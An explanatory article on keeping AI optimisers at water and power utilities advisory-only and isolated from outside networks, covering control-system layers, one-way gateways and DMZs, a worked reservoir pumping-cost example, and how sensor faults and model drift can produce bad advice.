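# Keeping AI optimisers advisory-only in water and energy utilities: limits on control and isolation from networks

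## AI optimisers and the control systems of water and power utilities

Water and electricity utilities run their pumps, valves, blowers and breakers through industrial computers, most of which follow rules that an engineer wrote in advance. Over the past decade, some utilities have added AI optimisers on top of these computers. An optimiser learns from a plant's own data and computes settings meant to cut cost or energy use while still meeting service limits, such as enough pressure in the mains or clean enough water at the outlet. It may only show these settings to a person, or it may send them directly to the equipment. It may run on a computer with no outside connection or in a vendor's data centre. Utilities and vendors disagree about both choices, and the cautious option is an optimiser that only advises and is isolated from outside networks.

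### What an optimiser decides

A typical decision in a waterworks is how much coagulant to add, a chemical such as alum that makes fine dirt clump together and sink. Operators at K-water, South Korea's state water company, used to set the dose from a laboratory test, a reference table and their own experience. According to *K-water AI·DT Water Treatment Plant* (Shin, 2025), they took more than 30 minutes to respond to a sudden change in water quality. The optimiser that replaced this routine reads temperature, pH, turbidity (cloudiness) and electrical conductivity as the measurements arrive. It sorts the raw water into one of ten types, predicts the right dose with regression models, and passes the result to the dosing equipment. K-water's system repeats its calculations every one to five minutes and also chooses valve openings, chlorine rates and which pumps to run.

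A main decision at a wastewater plant is how much air to blow into the water for the bacteria that clean it, and the blowers use a lot of electricity. Guri City, near Seoul, reported that a trial of its system cut blower air volume by 28% and chemical use by 14%, according to Asia Business Daily's *Stable Water Quality Management and Energy Savings*. Those are before-and-after figures, so some of the drop could come from weather or a lighter load. WTE's *Digital assistance developed in-house* describes software at a plant in Windeck, Germany, that predicts heavy rain and adjusts the sludge pumps several hours ahead, so that the bacteria are in the aeration basin when the extra water arrives.

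For a power station, the decision might be when to take a generator out of service for repair. CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), joint guidance from the US cyber-security agency and eight partner bodies, gives a hypothetical example. The software uses sensor data and maintenance records to warn of a failure 30 days ahead, and the operations team schedules the work. The result is a maintenance date rather than a machine setting, so the risk the agencies list, replacing a part too early, is mild.

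Grid control rooms have less time. The Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT) balances about 1,250 generating units against the demand of more than 27 million customers, second by second. Its staff need to know how much energy the state's batteries will hold later in the day before they can decide what other resources to use. ERCOT's *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025) describes a machine-learning tool that forecasts this energy two hours ahead in five-minute steps, and more coarsely up to a week ahead. ERCOT also sees a future use for language models in recommending emergency actions to operators, such as load shedding (cutting off some customers to keep the rest of the grid running).

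### From the operator's screen to the pump

Operational technology (OT) means the computers and networks that monitor and run physical equipment, as distinct from office IT. NIST, the US standards institute, describes the parts of an OT system in its 2023 *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security*. To see how they fit together, suppose an operator wants to raise the water level in a hilltop reservoir from three and a half metres to four.

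The operator types the new level, four metres, into a screen of the SCADA system (supervisory control and data acquisition), which operators use to monitor and command equipment across many sites. This level is the setpoint, the target value for a controller to maintain. A SCADA server in the control centre sends the setpoint by radio, telephone line or fibre to the pumping station's PLC (programmable logic controller), a small industrial computer that directly switches the pump. The PLC reads the level sensor, starts the motor because the water is below four metres, and stops it when the level reaches the setpoint, without anyone approving either action. The SCADA server polls the station at a fixed interval, perhaps every five seconds or every minute, and the historian, a database of past measurements and commands, stores the results. An optimiser gets much of its training data from the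 historian. Within a single large site, such as a power station, a distributed control system usually does the job that SCADA does across many sites.

An interlock can overrule all of these components. It is a simple protective rule or circuit that stops or starts equipment regardless of what other software commands. At this station it might be a float switch that cuts power to the motor when the water on the intake side runs low, because a pump that runs dry can wreck itself. Plants with more dangerous processes have whole safety systems built on the same idea. NIST notes that these are often fully independent of the ordinary controls, so that a fault in one does not disable the other, although some newer designs let the two communicate. An interlock protects only against the hazards its designer anticipated. The float switch would not stop a bad setpoint from leaving a reservoir half empty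 before a hot day.

Control engineers call the PLC's routine a closed loop because the measured level feeds back into the decision to pump. In the argument about AI, however, "closed-loop control" means that the optimiser's output goes to the equipment without a person approving each change, and "open loop" means that the optimiser only advises. A plant with an advisory-only optimiser therefore still has many closed loops in the engineer's sense, and they keep working whether or not anyone reads the optimiser's advice.

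### The Purdue model

Engineers commonly draw these systems as a stack of layers called the Purdue model, after Purdue University, with the physical process at the bottom and the company's offices at the top. CISA and its partners use the model to show where AI now appears.

| Level | What it contains | Typical AI use |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Sensors, valves, motors and other field devices | Source of data for training models |
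| 1 | PLCs and other local controllers | Small pre-trained models that flag anomalies, balance loads or hold a known safe state |
| 2 | SCADA, distributed control systems, operators' screens | Models that spot early signs of equipment trouble and alert operators |
| 3 | Site-wide systems, including historians | Maintenance forecasts; recommendations to operators |
| 4 and 5 | Office and business networks | Language models and agents for business processes; analysis of exported plant data |

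Predictive models mostly run at levels 0 to 3, and language models at levels 4 and 5. An optimiser typically uses historian data from level 3. To affect the process, its setpoint has to reach level 1, where a PLC carries it out.

The table reflects common practice but leaves out the contested use, which is AI that changes settings itself. None of its examples at level 2 or 3 does this, though K-water's dosing system does it all day. The layers are also less separate in practice than the drawing shows. CISA warns that some OT devices now arrive with AI built in and may need an internet connection to work, which would connect a machine near the bottom of the stack directly to the outside.

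### Conventional automation and learned optimisation

Hardly anyone in this dispute wants to remove automation. About 93% of North American water utilities have a SCADA system, according to a figure cited in *Adoption of Artificial Intelligence in Drinking Water Operations*, a survey of large US water utilities. A great deal of equipment starts, stops and adjusts itself without asking anyone. The workhorse for continuous adjustment is the PID (proportional-integral-derivative) controller, which computes its output from a fixed formula:

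$$u(t) = K_p\,e(t) + K_i \int_0^t e(\tau)\,d\tau + K_d\,\frac{de(t)}{dt}$$

Here *e* is the gap between the setpoint and the measurement, and *u* is the command, for instance a blower speed. The first term depends on the present gap, the second on the gap that has built up over time, and the third on how fast the gap is changing. An engineer picks the three constants *K* and can work out beforehand what the controller will do. The formula does not take into account tomorrow's rain or tonight's electricity price.

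A learned optimiser can take such things into account because its rule comes from data rather than from a programmer. Learned optimisers often run alongside conventional control software. At a water agency in California, Rockwell Automation piloted an AI application for the aeration process in which the existing PID controller still operates the equipment and the AI adjusts the controller's response as conditions change.

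The dispute is about the learned layer. Nobody can read its rule as they can read the PID formula, and it may behave oddly in conditions unlike those it learned from. The engineer Walski, cited in the survey, warns that AI models rely on the past being a good guide to the future, while many situations in a water system will never have appeared in the training data. The term "AI" can also refer to other layers. The definition CISA adopts is broad enough to include the ladder logic that PLCs have run for decades, though CISA's guidance concentrates on machine learning.

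The use of learned optimisation varies by country. In the US survey, which predates ChatGPT and is now dated, 12 of 49 utilities had used AI in some form and none had a fully integrated, full-scale installation. Shin lists 43 K-water plants in a national roll-out that ran from 2022 to 2024. Daejeon's waterworks scheduled its own automatic coagulant system for full operation from May 2025, according to Asia Business Daily's *Daejeon Waterworks Headquarters Begins Full Operation of AI-Based Automatic Coagulant Injection System*. MakinaRocks' *Deploying generative AI in security-sensitive operational environments using AI OS 'Runway'* (2026) announces a project to add generative AI to K-water's existing autonomous operations system.

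### Authority and connection

A utility that buys an optimiser makes two choices, and people often run them together. One is how much authority to give it.

In an offline study of the reservoir, an engineer runs the optimiser on last year's historian data and nothing at the plant changes. With advice, the screen shows a recommended setpoint of four metres by six in the morning, and the operator types it in or ignores it. With action after approval, the operator presses a button and the software sends the setpoint. Under bounded control, the software sends setpoints without waiting for approval, but separate logic rejects any setpoint outside a fixed range, such as three to four and a half metres, and any change faster than a fixed rate. Unrestricted control removes that logic, leaving only the interlocks.

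The step from advice to approval is probably the biggest engineering change on this scale, though it looks small to the operator. An advisory-only optimiser has no path through which software can change a setting. Adding an approve button creates one, and the only barrier to its use is that a person must click first.

Utilities and plant operators can move from advisory AI to automatic control. Asia Business Daily's *SK Ecoplant "AI Efficiently Manages Water Treatment Facilities and Incinerators"* reports that SK Ecoplant, a South Korean firm that runs such plants, first used AI to suggest settings to operators and then announced that the AI would choose and apply them itself. Such a change need not involve a new technique, because the software's authority depends on what the utility lets its output reach. *GenAI and AgenticAI for Water Utilities* (Chandrasekeran, 2025) rates traditional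 machine learning as low in autonomy, generative AI as medium and agentic AI (software that plans and carries out tasks) as high. K-water's system does not fit that ranking, because it uses random forests and similar traditional methods to dose drinking water automatically.

The other choice is how much to connect the system to outside networks. The options, from least to most connected, start with an air gap, which allows no connection at all. A one-way link lets data out but not in. A filtered two-way link allows traffic in both directions through firewalls and intermediate servers. In the most connected option, the optimiser runs in the cloud, on computers that someone else owns. Systems have generally become more connected. NIST says that early OT was isolated and ran on proprietary protocols, and that ordinary internet technology has since replaced much of it. Not every operator can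 move fully to the cloud. ERCOT lists limited use of cloud services among its obstacles, because the reliability standards it must follow may need new definitions before they can accommodate those services.

An advisory system can still be connected to outside networks. Chandrasekeran describes assistants that explain SCADA alarms to operators in plain language, and notes that closed models such as GPT-4 make the utility dependent on a vendor. Such a model runs on remote servers, so alarm data has to leave the plant even though the assistant controls no equipment. ERCOT's battery forecasts are a milder case because they reach staff through a web platform inside the organisation.

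An AI optimiser that changes a plant's settings itself can also run without an internet connection. RLCore's *The RL Tune Architecture* lists what a treatment plant needs to install the company's learned controller: an actuator such as a valve or a blower, a sensor that measures the result, and real-time access to read from and write to the control system "from an on-premises server without an internet connection". These requirements do not prove that the controller is air-gapped, because the plant network around the server might have its own outside connections.

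If the optimiser sits outside the plant and its only link is one-way, carrying data out, it cannot control anything, whatever authority the utility would like to give it. A utility that wants both isolation and automatic control has to put the optimiser inside the plant.

### Why supply and safety come first

Office IT departments prioritise keeping data confidential and correct, and they can usually reboot a server that malfunctions. For operational technology (OT), NIST ranks human safety first, followed by protection of the process, and adds that even a momentary stoppage may be unacceptable. Operators plan outages days or weeks ahead. OT equipment stays in place for 10 to 15 years, compared with three to five in an office, so a poor decision has longer-lasting effects.

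A failure at one utility can also spread to others. In one of NIST's examples, a grid operator loses the microwave link that carries its SCADA traffic. Without monitoring and control, a large generating unit goes offline, a substation loses power, and the resulting imbalance causes a wide-area blackout. Water treatment and sewage collection also stop because they run on electricity. A utility that takes a risk to improve efficiency therefore also imposes it on people who get none of the savings.

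The saving from an AI optimiser is often modest. Blue Dot Network's *Hwaseong Water Treatment Plant Background*, a profile from an international scheme that certifies infrastructure projects, reports a projected saving of about 9.5 billion won a year if K-water's model runs at 43 plants, or about 220 million won (roughly $160,000) per plant. One serious contamination incident could plausibly cost a plant as much as it saves in many years.

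This ranking of priorities is not by itself a reason to keep an optimiser advisory, because the aim of keeping safe water flowing can support arguments both for and against automatic control. One respondent to the US survey wrote that a water system "should never be 'set on automatic'" and that experienced staff should always watch over it. Blue Dot Network counts it as a strength of the Hwaseong plant that the system adjusts without waiting for anyone when heavy rain muddies the water.

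## How an advisory-only, isolated optimiser works

In the cautious design, plant data flows out of the control network to the optimiser, and the optimiser's recommendations reach the plant only when an operator types a setpoint into SCADA.

### Getting measurements out

CISA and ASD's ACSC, the US and Australian agencies that led the joint guidance on AI in OT, prefer a push-based design. A program inside the control network sends data out on its own schedule, and the AI system works with what it receives. Letting the optimiser query the historian whenever it needs data would be simplest, but it would give a computer outside the control network a permanent way in.

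*Secure connectivity principles for Operational Technology (OT)*, published by the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) and seven partner agencies in January 2026, applies the same idea to the historian. The utility sends the historian's data by one-way transfer to a second historian in a demilitarised zone (DMZ), a buffer network between the control network and everything else. Office systems and analysis tools query this copy. An attacker who breaks into it can read a great deal of plant data but can't reach the pumps from there.

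An ordinary network connection carries data both ways even when it is used only to send data out, because the receiving computer replies, if only to acknowledge what it received. An attacker who controls the receiver may be able to put something harmful in the reply. A one-way gateway removes the reply. It usually has a light source on the sending side and a light detector on the receiving side, joined by a single optical fibre, and the receiving side has no part that could transmit.

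Historian software normally relies on replies, so the gateway needs extra software at both ends. Waterfall Security's *Securing The Digital Nuclear Generation Perimeter*, a vendor's account of its own product, describes gateways that replicate servers and emulate industrial devices. Outside users query the replica as they would the original. Another vendor page, Owl Cyber Defense's *Nuclear Power Facility Meets US Nuclear Regulatory Commission Cybersecurity Regulations*, describes a nuclear plant that copies its historian to the corporate network in this way. The sending side gets no confirmation that a record arrived, so it has to number the records to let the receiving side detect gaps.

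Engineers sometimes call a network isolated even when it has a link that sends data out. In a presentation on the Hanford plant in Washington state, which treats radioactive waste, Amentum describes a control network with "no connections to the outside world". However, the equipment listed for that network includes a data archive and the transmitting server of a Waterfall gateway. Anyone comparing "isolated" installations therefore needs to check whether data leaves them, and how.

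### Checking the data

A one-way gateway guarantees only that data flows in one direction. NCSC warns that a data diode lacks the wider checks of a full security gateway, so it can let wrong measurements through. The utility can run those checks on a staging server, where it holds and logs the exported data before the optimiser reads it. CISA and ASD's ACSC recommend this kind of audited staging for data going to business networks.

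NCSC advises utilities to check data against a schema, a written description of the formats and values the receiver should accept, and to reject any data that doesn't match. For a reservoir, the schema might allow one reading a minute, from a named sensor, between zero and 6,000 m³. This check rejects a negative volume from a broken transmitter, but it accepts a wrong reading within the allowed range. A limit on the rate of change catches sudden jumps. Detecting slow drift requires a balance check, which compares the change in measured volume with the inflow and outflow recorded by the flow meters.

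NIST notes that an intruder could also replay, alter or forge sensor readings, because many sensors and the protocols they use have no authentication. For the most critical processes, it suggests a separate network that monitors the field signals, or a digital twin, which is a running simulation of the plant. Staff can compare the simulated values with the measured ones.

### Calculating a pumping schedule

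A hypothetical example shows what the optimiser does with the data. A town uses 500 m³ of water an hour. One pump delivers 1,000 m³ an hour and draws 200 kW. Electricity costs €0.10 per kWh during the eight night hours and €0.25 during the sixteen day hours. The reservoir holds 6,000 m³, and the utility keeps 2,000 m³ of that in reserve, enough to supply the town for four hours.

For each hour *t*, let *u* be 1 if the pump runs and 0 if it does not. The optimiser looks for the pattern with the lowest energy cost over the day:

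$$\min_{u_1,\dots,u_{24}} \sum_{t=1}^{24} c_t\,P\,u_t$$

subject to

$$V_t = V_{t-1} + Q\,u_t - D_t, \qquad V_{\min} \le V_t \le V_{\max}, \qquad V_{24} \ge V_0, \qquad u_t \in \{0,1\}$$

*c* is the electricity price, *P* the pump's power, *Q* the volume it delivers in an hour, *D* the hour's demand and *V* the volume in the reservoir. The first condition tracks the reservoir's volume, and the second keeps that volume between the reserve and the reservoir's capacity. The third requires the reservoir to end the day with at least as much water as it started with, so the optimiser can't cut costs by running it down. The last requires the pump to be either on or off.

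The town uses 12,000 m³ a day, so the pump has to run for twelve hours on any schedule. An hour of pumping costs €20 at night and €50 by day.

Suppose the PLC starts the pump when the volume falls to 2,000 m³ and stops it at 4,000 m³. The reservoir gains 500 m³ an hour while the pump runs and loses the same amount while it is off, so the pump alternates between four hours on and four hours off. If the reservoir is at its reserve when the night tariff begins, the pump runs for four night hours and eight day hours. The bill is 4 × €20 + 8 × €50 = €480.

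The optimiser recommends raising the stop volume to 6,000 m³ for the night and returning it to 4,000 m³ in the morning. The pump then runs through all eight night hours and fills the reservoir. It stays off for the first eight hours of the day while the volume falls back to 2,000 m³, runs for four hours, and stays off for the last four. This costs 8 × €20 + 4 × €50 = €360. No schedule can be cheaper, because this one uses every cheap hour.

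The utility saves €120 a day, or about €44,000 a year, by changing one number twice a day. If it kept 3,000 m³ in reserve instead of 2,000, it would have two more hours of emergency supply, but the reservoir would have room for only seven hours of night pumping and the daily bill would rise by €30 to €390. The utility's managers should choose the reserve, and the optimiser should receive it as a fixed limit.

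If demand were constant, a timer could do the same job. Learning becomes useful when demand changes with the weather, the weekday and school holidays, because the optimiser then has to forecast *D* before it can schedule anything. The reserve is there partly to cover errors in that forecast.

### From the recommendation to the setpoint

An instruction to raise the stop volume to 6,000 m³, shown alone, gives the operator little basis for judging it. A useful screen also shows the reason (cheap power until morning), the demand forecast, the expected saving and the lowest volume the plan should reach. It shows how old the newest measurement is and when the advice expires. CISA and ASD's ACSC encourage operators to request such explanations. They also want utilities to train staff to check AI output against other evidence, such as a second sensor, a voltage reading or what staff can see and hear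 themselves.

In the two agencies' example of a maintenance system with read-only access, a statistical test provides a further check by flagging predictions far outside the usual range. For the reservoir, a similar test would flag a sudden recommendation to keep the pump off all night.

In the same example, the agencies would ideally show the AI's monitoring displays within the operators' existing screens. This fits poorly with strict isolation because those screens belong to the control network, so the data would have to travel back in. A utility with a one-way gateway can instead put a second monitor in the control room, connected only to the optimiser's network. The operator reads from that monitor and types into the existing screen. This takes a few seconds and allows typing errors, so SCADA should reject impossible entries such as 60,000 m³.

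The optimiser logs the time, inputs and output of each calculation, and SCADA logs which operator entered which setpoint. Because the historian stores setpoints along with measurements, the operator's decision reaches the optimiser's side in the next export. Engineers can then compare the advice with what the operator did, and see what happened in the reservoir afterwards, without any return link. The historian does not store the operator's reason for refusing advice, so somebody has to write it down.

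### Why the network has to enforce read-only access

Optimisers often have a read-only mode, a software setting that lets them read plant data but not send commands. This setting is weak protection on its own, because an administrator can change it by mistake, an update can reset it, and an attacker who takes over the optimiser's computer can switch it off. It also leaves the route to the controllers in place, and a PLC whose protocol lacks authentication may accept a command from any computer that can reach it.

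A firewall between the optimiser and the controllers is stronger because it is a separate device. Some firewalls use deep packet inspection to examine the content of each message, so they can pass a read command and block a write command, but they still depend on correct rules. NCSC adds that a device that decrypts traffic to inspect it becomes a highly trusted point, and that an attacker who compromises it can undermine the protected communications. A data diode has no physical return path, so a configuration error on a device or in the network cannot restore one.

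Merely reading from a control network can also do damage. NIST describes a ping sweep, a scan that asks every address on a network whether a device is present, on a live SCADA network that controlled nine-foot robotic arms. One arm, whose controller was on standby, swung round 180 degrees. Another sweep froze a system in a chip factory and ruined $50,000 worth of wafers. Nobody had sent either machine a command to move or stop. An optimiser that polls old controllers every few seconds also puts unfamiliar traffic on a control network, even if it never writes a value. If the control network instead pushes its data out through a one-way gateway, no outside queries enter it.

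An accident at the Hatch nuclear plant in Georgia in 2008 shows how a computer with a two-way connection can unintentionally affect a control system. According to NIST, staff installed a software update on a single Windows computer. When the computer rebooted, it reset data on the control system, and the safety systems treated the missing data as a drop in the cooling water and shut the plant down for 48 hours. If that computer needed only to receive data, a one-way link would have prevented the reset from reaching the control system.

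Physical switches can protect the controllers. Many PLCs have a key switch with a "Run" position, and NIST recommends leaving it there except while someone is programming the device. This helps protect the program, but the network barrier is still needed because setpoints have to change during normal running.

### Air gaps, one-way gateways and buffer zones

An air gap, a one-way gateway and a DMZ all separate the control network from the outside, but they allow different things through. The differences matter most when the vendor has retrained the model or fixed a software fault.

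Data leaves an air-gapped plant only when somebody carries it out. If a reservoir gains or loses 500 m³ an hour, data carried out weekly on a USB drive is too old for live advice, so the optimiser has to run inside the plant. The air gap then separates the optimiser from the internet but not from the PLCs, so the utility needs a second barrier inside the plant. NIST gives the example of a one-way gateway between levels 2 and 3 of the Purdue model, which can protect the controllers from an incident at the levels above.

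Retrained models reach an air-gapped plant on portable media. NIST's *Reducing the Cybersecurity Risks of Portable Storage Media in OT Environments* (2025) lists controls that make up a workable routine. The utility uses only drives it bought itself, labels each one with the network it may be used on, and keeps them locked away. An authorised employee scans the drive for malware, write-protects it if the plant only needs to read from it, and plugs it into a machine that accepts only approved devices. A log records who used the drive, its serial number and the time. Staff scan the drive again afterwards and reformat it before using it elsewhere.

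They also compare the file's hash, a short fingerprint computed from its contents, with the one the sender supplied. A matching hash shows that the file did not change in transit, but neither it nor a clean malware scan shows that the retrained model gives good advice.

When a one-way gateway sends data to an optimiser outside the control network, engineers can retrain the optimiser on the replica historian and install the new model there. Nothing has to enter the control network for this update, because operators enter any pump changes by hand. This is a considerable advantage over an air gap, but only for the optimiser. The PLCs, the SCADA server and the sending half of the gateway still need occasional updates, which have to come in on portable media or by some other controlled route.

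A second diode, pointing inwards, could deliver these updates, but NCSC objects to pairing diodes in opposite directions when software on the trusted side handles untrusted content and coordinates the traffic. That arrangement amounts to an ordinary two-way connection with expensive hardware. NCSC does accept diodes for bringing data that is hard to inspect into an isolated monitoring network. For untrusted content, it expects hardware to verify at least the structure of the data before any software on the trusted side reads it.

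If the utility has a DMZ, a buffer zone with firewalls on both sides, updates can travel over the network. The vendor's file goes to an update server in the DMZ, staff check it there, and a computer in the control network fetches it. NCSC recommends that all connections start from inside the control network. It also recommends that a vendor who needs remote access connect to an intermediary in the DMZ, which relays the session. The utility can open that access for an hour and then close it.

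The convenience depends on the firewall rules. NIST recommends allowing only neighbouring levels to communicate, so that an office computer cannot reach a PLC directly. It finds that rules for outgoing traffic vary considerably in practice, and advises making them as strict as those for incoming traffic. The equipment at the boundary also needs prompt patches, because it is the part outsiders can reach.

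| | Air gap | One-way gateway | DMZ with firewalls |
|---|---|---|---|
| How plant data reaches the optimiser | Over the plant's own network; a person carries any copies out | Continuous copy to a replica historian | Continuous copy to a historian in the DMZ |
| Where a live optimiser can run | Inside the plant | Outside the control network | In the DMZ or beyond it |
| How a retrained model arrives | Portable media | Installed outside; nothing enters the control network | Through an update server in the DMZ |
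| Vendor support | Site visit | Vendor can see data but change nothing in the plant | Relayed remote session |
| What would open a path for commands | A new cable, modem or radio link | New hardware | A changed rule or a compromised firewall |

The last row matters for the optimiser's authority as well as for security. With a DMZ, "advisory-only" is a policy that an engineer can reverse in minutes by editing a rule, whereas reversing it with a one-way gateway requires someone to buy and install equipment, which other people will probably notice.

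Utilities can combine the methods. The NCSC design for the historian copies data one way into a DMZ, a buffer zone where other systems can query the copy without sending anything back to the control network. This is probably the best arrangement for an advisory optimiser if the utility can run it. *Cybersecurity for the Water and Wastewater Sector* (Tang, Marron and colleagues, 2026) lists firewalls, data diodes and one-way gateways among the options for dividing a water utility's network. It also reports that 54% of US community water systems serve 500 people or fewer. A utility of that size may have nobody who can maintain a DMZ, so not using an optimiser may be the sounder choice.

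Whichever route the model takes, the utility has to test it before operators rely on it. CISA and ASD's ACSC recommend starting on dedicated test equipment, moving to more realistic systems outside production, and only then trying the software in the live plant. An advisory optimiser is fairly easy to test because engineers can run the old and new models on last month's data and examine every hour in which the recommendations differ.

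Updates to the control equipment itself deserve more caution. NIST describes a security patch that NASA staff applied to a component controlling a large engineering oven. The patch and the reboot that followed stopped the oven, causing a fire that destroyed spacecraft hardware. The reboot also interfered with the alarms, so nobody discovered the fire for three and a half hours.

### Interlocks and fallback control

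An interlock protects against a bad recommendation only if no single fault can affect both it and the optimiser. At the hypothetical reservoir, a float switch hangs at the 1,500 m³ level. When the water falls below it, the switch closes a circuit that starts the pump. The wires run directly to the motor starter, bypassing the level sensor, the PLC's program and SCADA. The switch still depends on the pump, the power supply and its own moving parts, so staff have to test it.

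Fallback control takes over when the optimiser is absent or distrusted. Here it is the PLC's fixed rule of starting at 2,000 m³ and stopping at 4,000 m³. The next fallback is manual operation, where someone at the pumping station reads a gauge and presses a button. CISA and ASD's ACSC recommend both kinds of fallback for any process that uses AI. They also recommend that utilities decide in advance how badly the AI must perform before they return to the conventional system.

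For the reservoir, sensible triggers would include measurements more than ten minutes old, a failed balance check, and advice that breaks one of the limits. The optimiser should then remove its recommendation from the screen, because showing an old number that looks current is worse than showing nothing.

If the optimiser fails, operators only have to put the stop volume back to 4,000 m³ and ignore the second monitor, because the optimiser never controlled the pump. An optimiser that sends setpoints itself needs additional systems to detect its failure and transfer control without suddenly disturbing the process. The advisory design avoids that problem but leaves a smaller one, since an operator may forget to lower the stop volume from 6,000 m³ if the optimiser fails during the night.

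In this example the mistake is harmless. The pump would alternate between eight hours on and eight hours off, so over two days it would run for eight night hours and sixteen day hours. That averages €480 a day, the same as the normal fallback. The water would stay between the reservoir's reserve level and its brim. Losing the optimiser therefore costs the utility €120 a day but does not cause it to lose any water, as long as the level sensor, the PLC and the pump keep working.

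A fallback can also trigger too easily. NIST explains that OT equipment usually fails to a known state that should prevent injury and damage, and that a lost network connection can cause this. It advises utilities to define how much disruption the equipment can tolerate before it fails to that state. The shutdown at Hatch happened because safety systems treated missing data as a lack of water. A pumping station that stopped whenever the optimiser's network went down would interrupt the water supply, when the utility need only have lost the optimiser's savings.

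NCSC asks utilities to check, before adding any connection, whether they could keep operating by hand without it and whether they have tested the procedure. It also recommends a plan for cutting the site off from outside networks during an attack. A site protected only by ordinary network controls may have to cut every connection. A site with a data diode may be able to keep that link running while it disconnects the rest, with extra checks that the values arriving outside look normal. An advisory optimiser fed by the diode could keep giving advice during the incident, although operators might reasonably prefer the manual fallback until they know what the attacker affected.

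### A drifting level sensor

The example changes if the level sensor drifts. Eight hours into the day tariff, the pump has been off since morning and the reservoir has fallen from 6,000 m³ to 2,000 m³, but the sensor shows 3,500 m³. Using correct arithmetic on the wrong reading, the optimiser calculates that 1,500 m³ remain above the reserve, enough for three hours at 500 m³ an hour, and recommends waiting three hours before pumping.

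| Hours after the advice | Sensor shows | True volume if the pump waits | True volume with the float switch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3,500 m³ | 2,000 m³ | 2,000 m³ |
| 1 | 3,000 m³ | 1,500 m³ | 1,500 m³; pump starts |
| 2 | 2,500 m³ | 1,000 m³ | 2,000 m³ |
| 3 | 2,000 m³ | 500 m³ | 2,500 m³ |

The sensor column assumes that the error stays at 1,500 m³ and, in the last two rows, that the pump stays off. After three hours the reservoir would hold 500 m³, one hour's supply. Nobody would have lost water yet, but the town would run out of water within an hour if the pump then failed to start.

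The result could be worse if the drift continued. Suppose the error had grown evenly during the eight hours. The displayed volume would be falling by about 310 m³ an hour while the true volume fell by 500 m³. The display would take almost five hours to reach 2,000 m³, so an operator who waited for that reading would act too late, because the reservoir would be empty after four.

The operator can prevent all of this by checking the display against the town's water use. The reservoir was full in the morning, the pump has been off for eight hours, and the town uses 500 m³ an hour, so 4,000 m³ must have gone and 2,000 m³ should remain. An operator who does this sum will distrust the display, start the pump at once and keep the whole reserve. But the advisory design guarantees only a chance to notice the error, and an operator who accepts the recommendation without checking adds no protection.

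The float switch works even if nobody notices the sensor fault. It starts the pump after one hour, when 1,500 m³ remain, so the fault uses up a quarter of the reserve instead of three quarters. If the circuit keeps the pump running until someone resets it, the reservoir gains 500 m³ an hour and would take nine hours to fill. That leaves time to find the cause, and the unexpected start gives the operator a reason to look for it. Protecting against the opposite fault, a sensor that reads too low and causes an overflow, requires a second switch near the top of the reservoir.

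Isolation does not help here. The false reading came from a legitimate sensor inside the control network and left by the approved route. A one-way gateway would copy 3,500 m³ to the replica historian just as it would copy the correct figure. An air gap or a DMZ would not help either, because no outsider was involved and no forbidden message crossed a boundary.

Switching off the optimiser would not fix the fault either. The PLC's fixed rule uses the same sensor, so with the same constant error it would also leave the pump off until the display showed 2,000 m³, when the true volume would be 500 m³. The fallback protects against losing the optimiser, but detecting a bad measurement requires separate evidence, which the balance check could have provided. If the drift grew evenly, the gap between the sensor and the flow meters would have widened by about 190 m³ each hour. An alarm set at a 500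 m³ difference would then have sounded less than three hours into the day, more than five hours before the optimiser gave its bad advice.

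## The case for keeping the optimiser advisory

Supporters of advisory-only use would rather give operators the chance to catch a bad recommendation, such as the one from the drifting level sensor, than gain the extra savings from automatic control. A serious failure at a waterworks is rare but can make many people ill, and a learned model is most likely to be wrong in conditions it was not trained on. An automatic system can also act on an error many times before anyone notices. An operator who enters each setpoint can stop this and remains accountable for the result. Supporters add that the utility loses little money, because most of the savings come from decisions slow enough for a person to make.

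### Rare failures and modest savings

*Rewards, risks and responsible deployment of artificial intelligence in water systems* (2023) lists many ways AI could improve treatment plants and pipe networks, but warns that its spread could lead to "system-wide compromise" through design errors, malfunctions or cyberattacks. Failures on that scale would be too rare for a utility to estimate their frequency from its own experience.

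A simple comparison shows why supporters think this uncertainty favours caution. Let *S* be the yearly saving under automatic control, and *f* the share of it that the utility would keep if the optimiser only advised. Let Δ*p* be the extra yearly chance of a serious incident under automatic control, and *C* the cost of one incident. On cost alone, automatic control is better only if

$$(1-f)\,S > \Delta p \times C$$

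K-water's projected saving was roughly $160,000 a year per plant. If an advisory optimiser achieved 80% of this, automatic control would add $32,000 a year per plant. If a serious contamination incident cost $30 million, one extra incident in about 940 years of plant operation would cancel that gain.

Nobody can rule out a risk this small by watching plants run. If 43 plants ran for two years without an incident, the 95% upper confidence limit on the incident rate would be about 3.5% a year, more than thirty times the break-even rate. The 43 plants would have to run for about 65 years without an incident to bring the limit down to the break-even rate.

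But Δ*p* could also be negative, because a system that reacts faster than K-water's operators did might prevent an incident. Operating records are too short to show that either. The comparison therefore persuades only someone who already thinks automatic control is riskier. The reasons for thinking so come from how learned models fail.

### Water unlike the training data

K-water's dosing system uses random forests, among other methods. A random forest predicts a dose by averaging the doses from similar past cases. An average cannot exceed the largest value in it, so the forest can never recommend more coagulant than the highest dose in its records.

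Suppose the muddiest water in those records had a turbidity of 300 units and needed 40 milligrams of coagulant per litre. A storm then brings water at 900 units. The forest still recommends 40 milligrams or less, and the number on the screen looks normal. If the water needs more, fine dirt stays in suspension and reaches the filters, along with any microbes attached to it.

When river water falls outside the range of the optimiser's training data, the operator has probably never seen such water either, but can run a jar test. The operator fills several beakers with the water, adds a different dose of coagulant to each and sees which one clears best. This gives evidence about today's water that the optimiser does not have. The test is slow, though, and the operator has to realise that it is needed. A well-designed screen would help by showing when a measurement lies outside the training range.

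CISA and its partner agencies warn that industrial data sets often lack safety-related edge cases, and that capturing them requires the knowledge of experienced operators. They also warn of drift, in which a model becomes less accurate because the plant has changed and its old records no longer describe the process. For instance, when a utility switches to a different coagulant, years of earlier dosing data become misleading.

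Many utilities also struggle to use the data they have. In a water survey by the engineering firm Black & Veatch (2026), 70% of respondents said they collected enough data, but only 19% thought they used it effectively.

### Errors that repeat before anyone notices

Suppose the sensor that measures leftover chlorine in treated water starts to read too high. An automatic optimiser recalculates every five minutes and cuts the dose by 2% each time, because the water seems to have chlorine to spare. No single cut looks alarming, but the dose is 22% lower after an hour and more than 50% lower after three. A low-chlorine alarm that uses the same sensor would not sound.

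An operator who receives advice every three hours would have made at most one change in that time. A 2% cut would have had little effect, and most operators would question a recommendation to halve the dose. CISA and its partners urge caution about AI that influences control directly because problems can grow before operators notice them.

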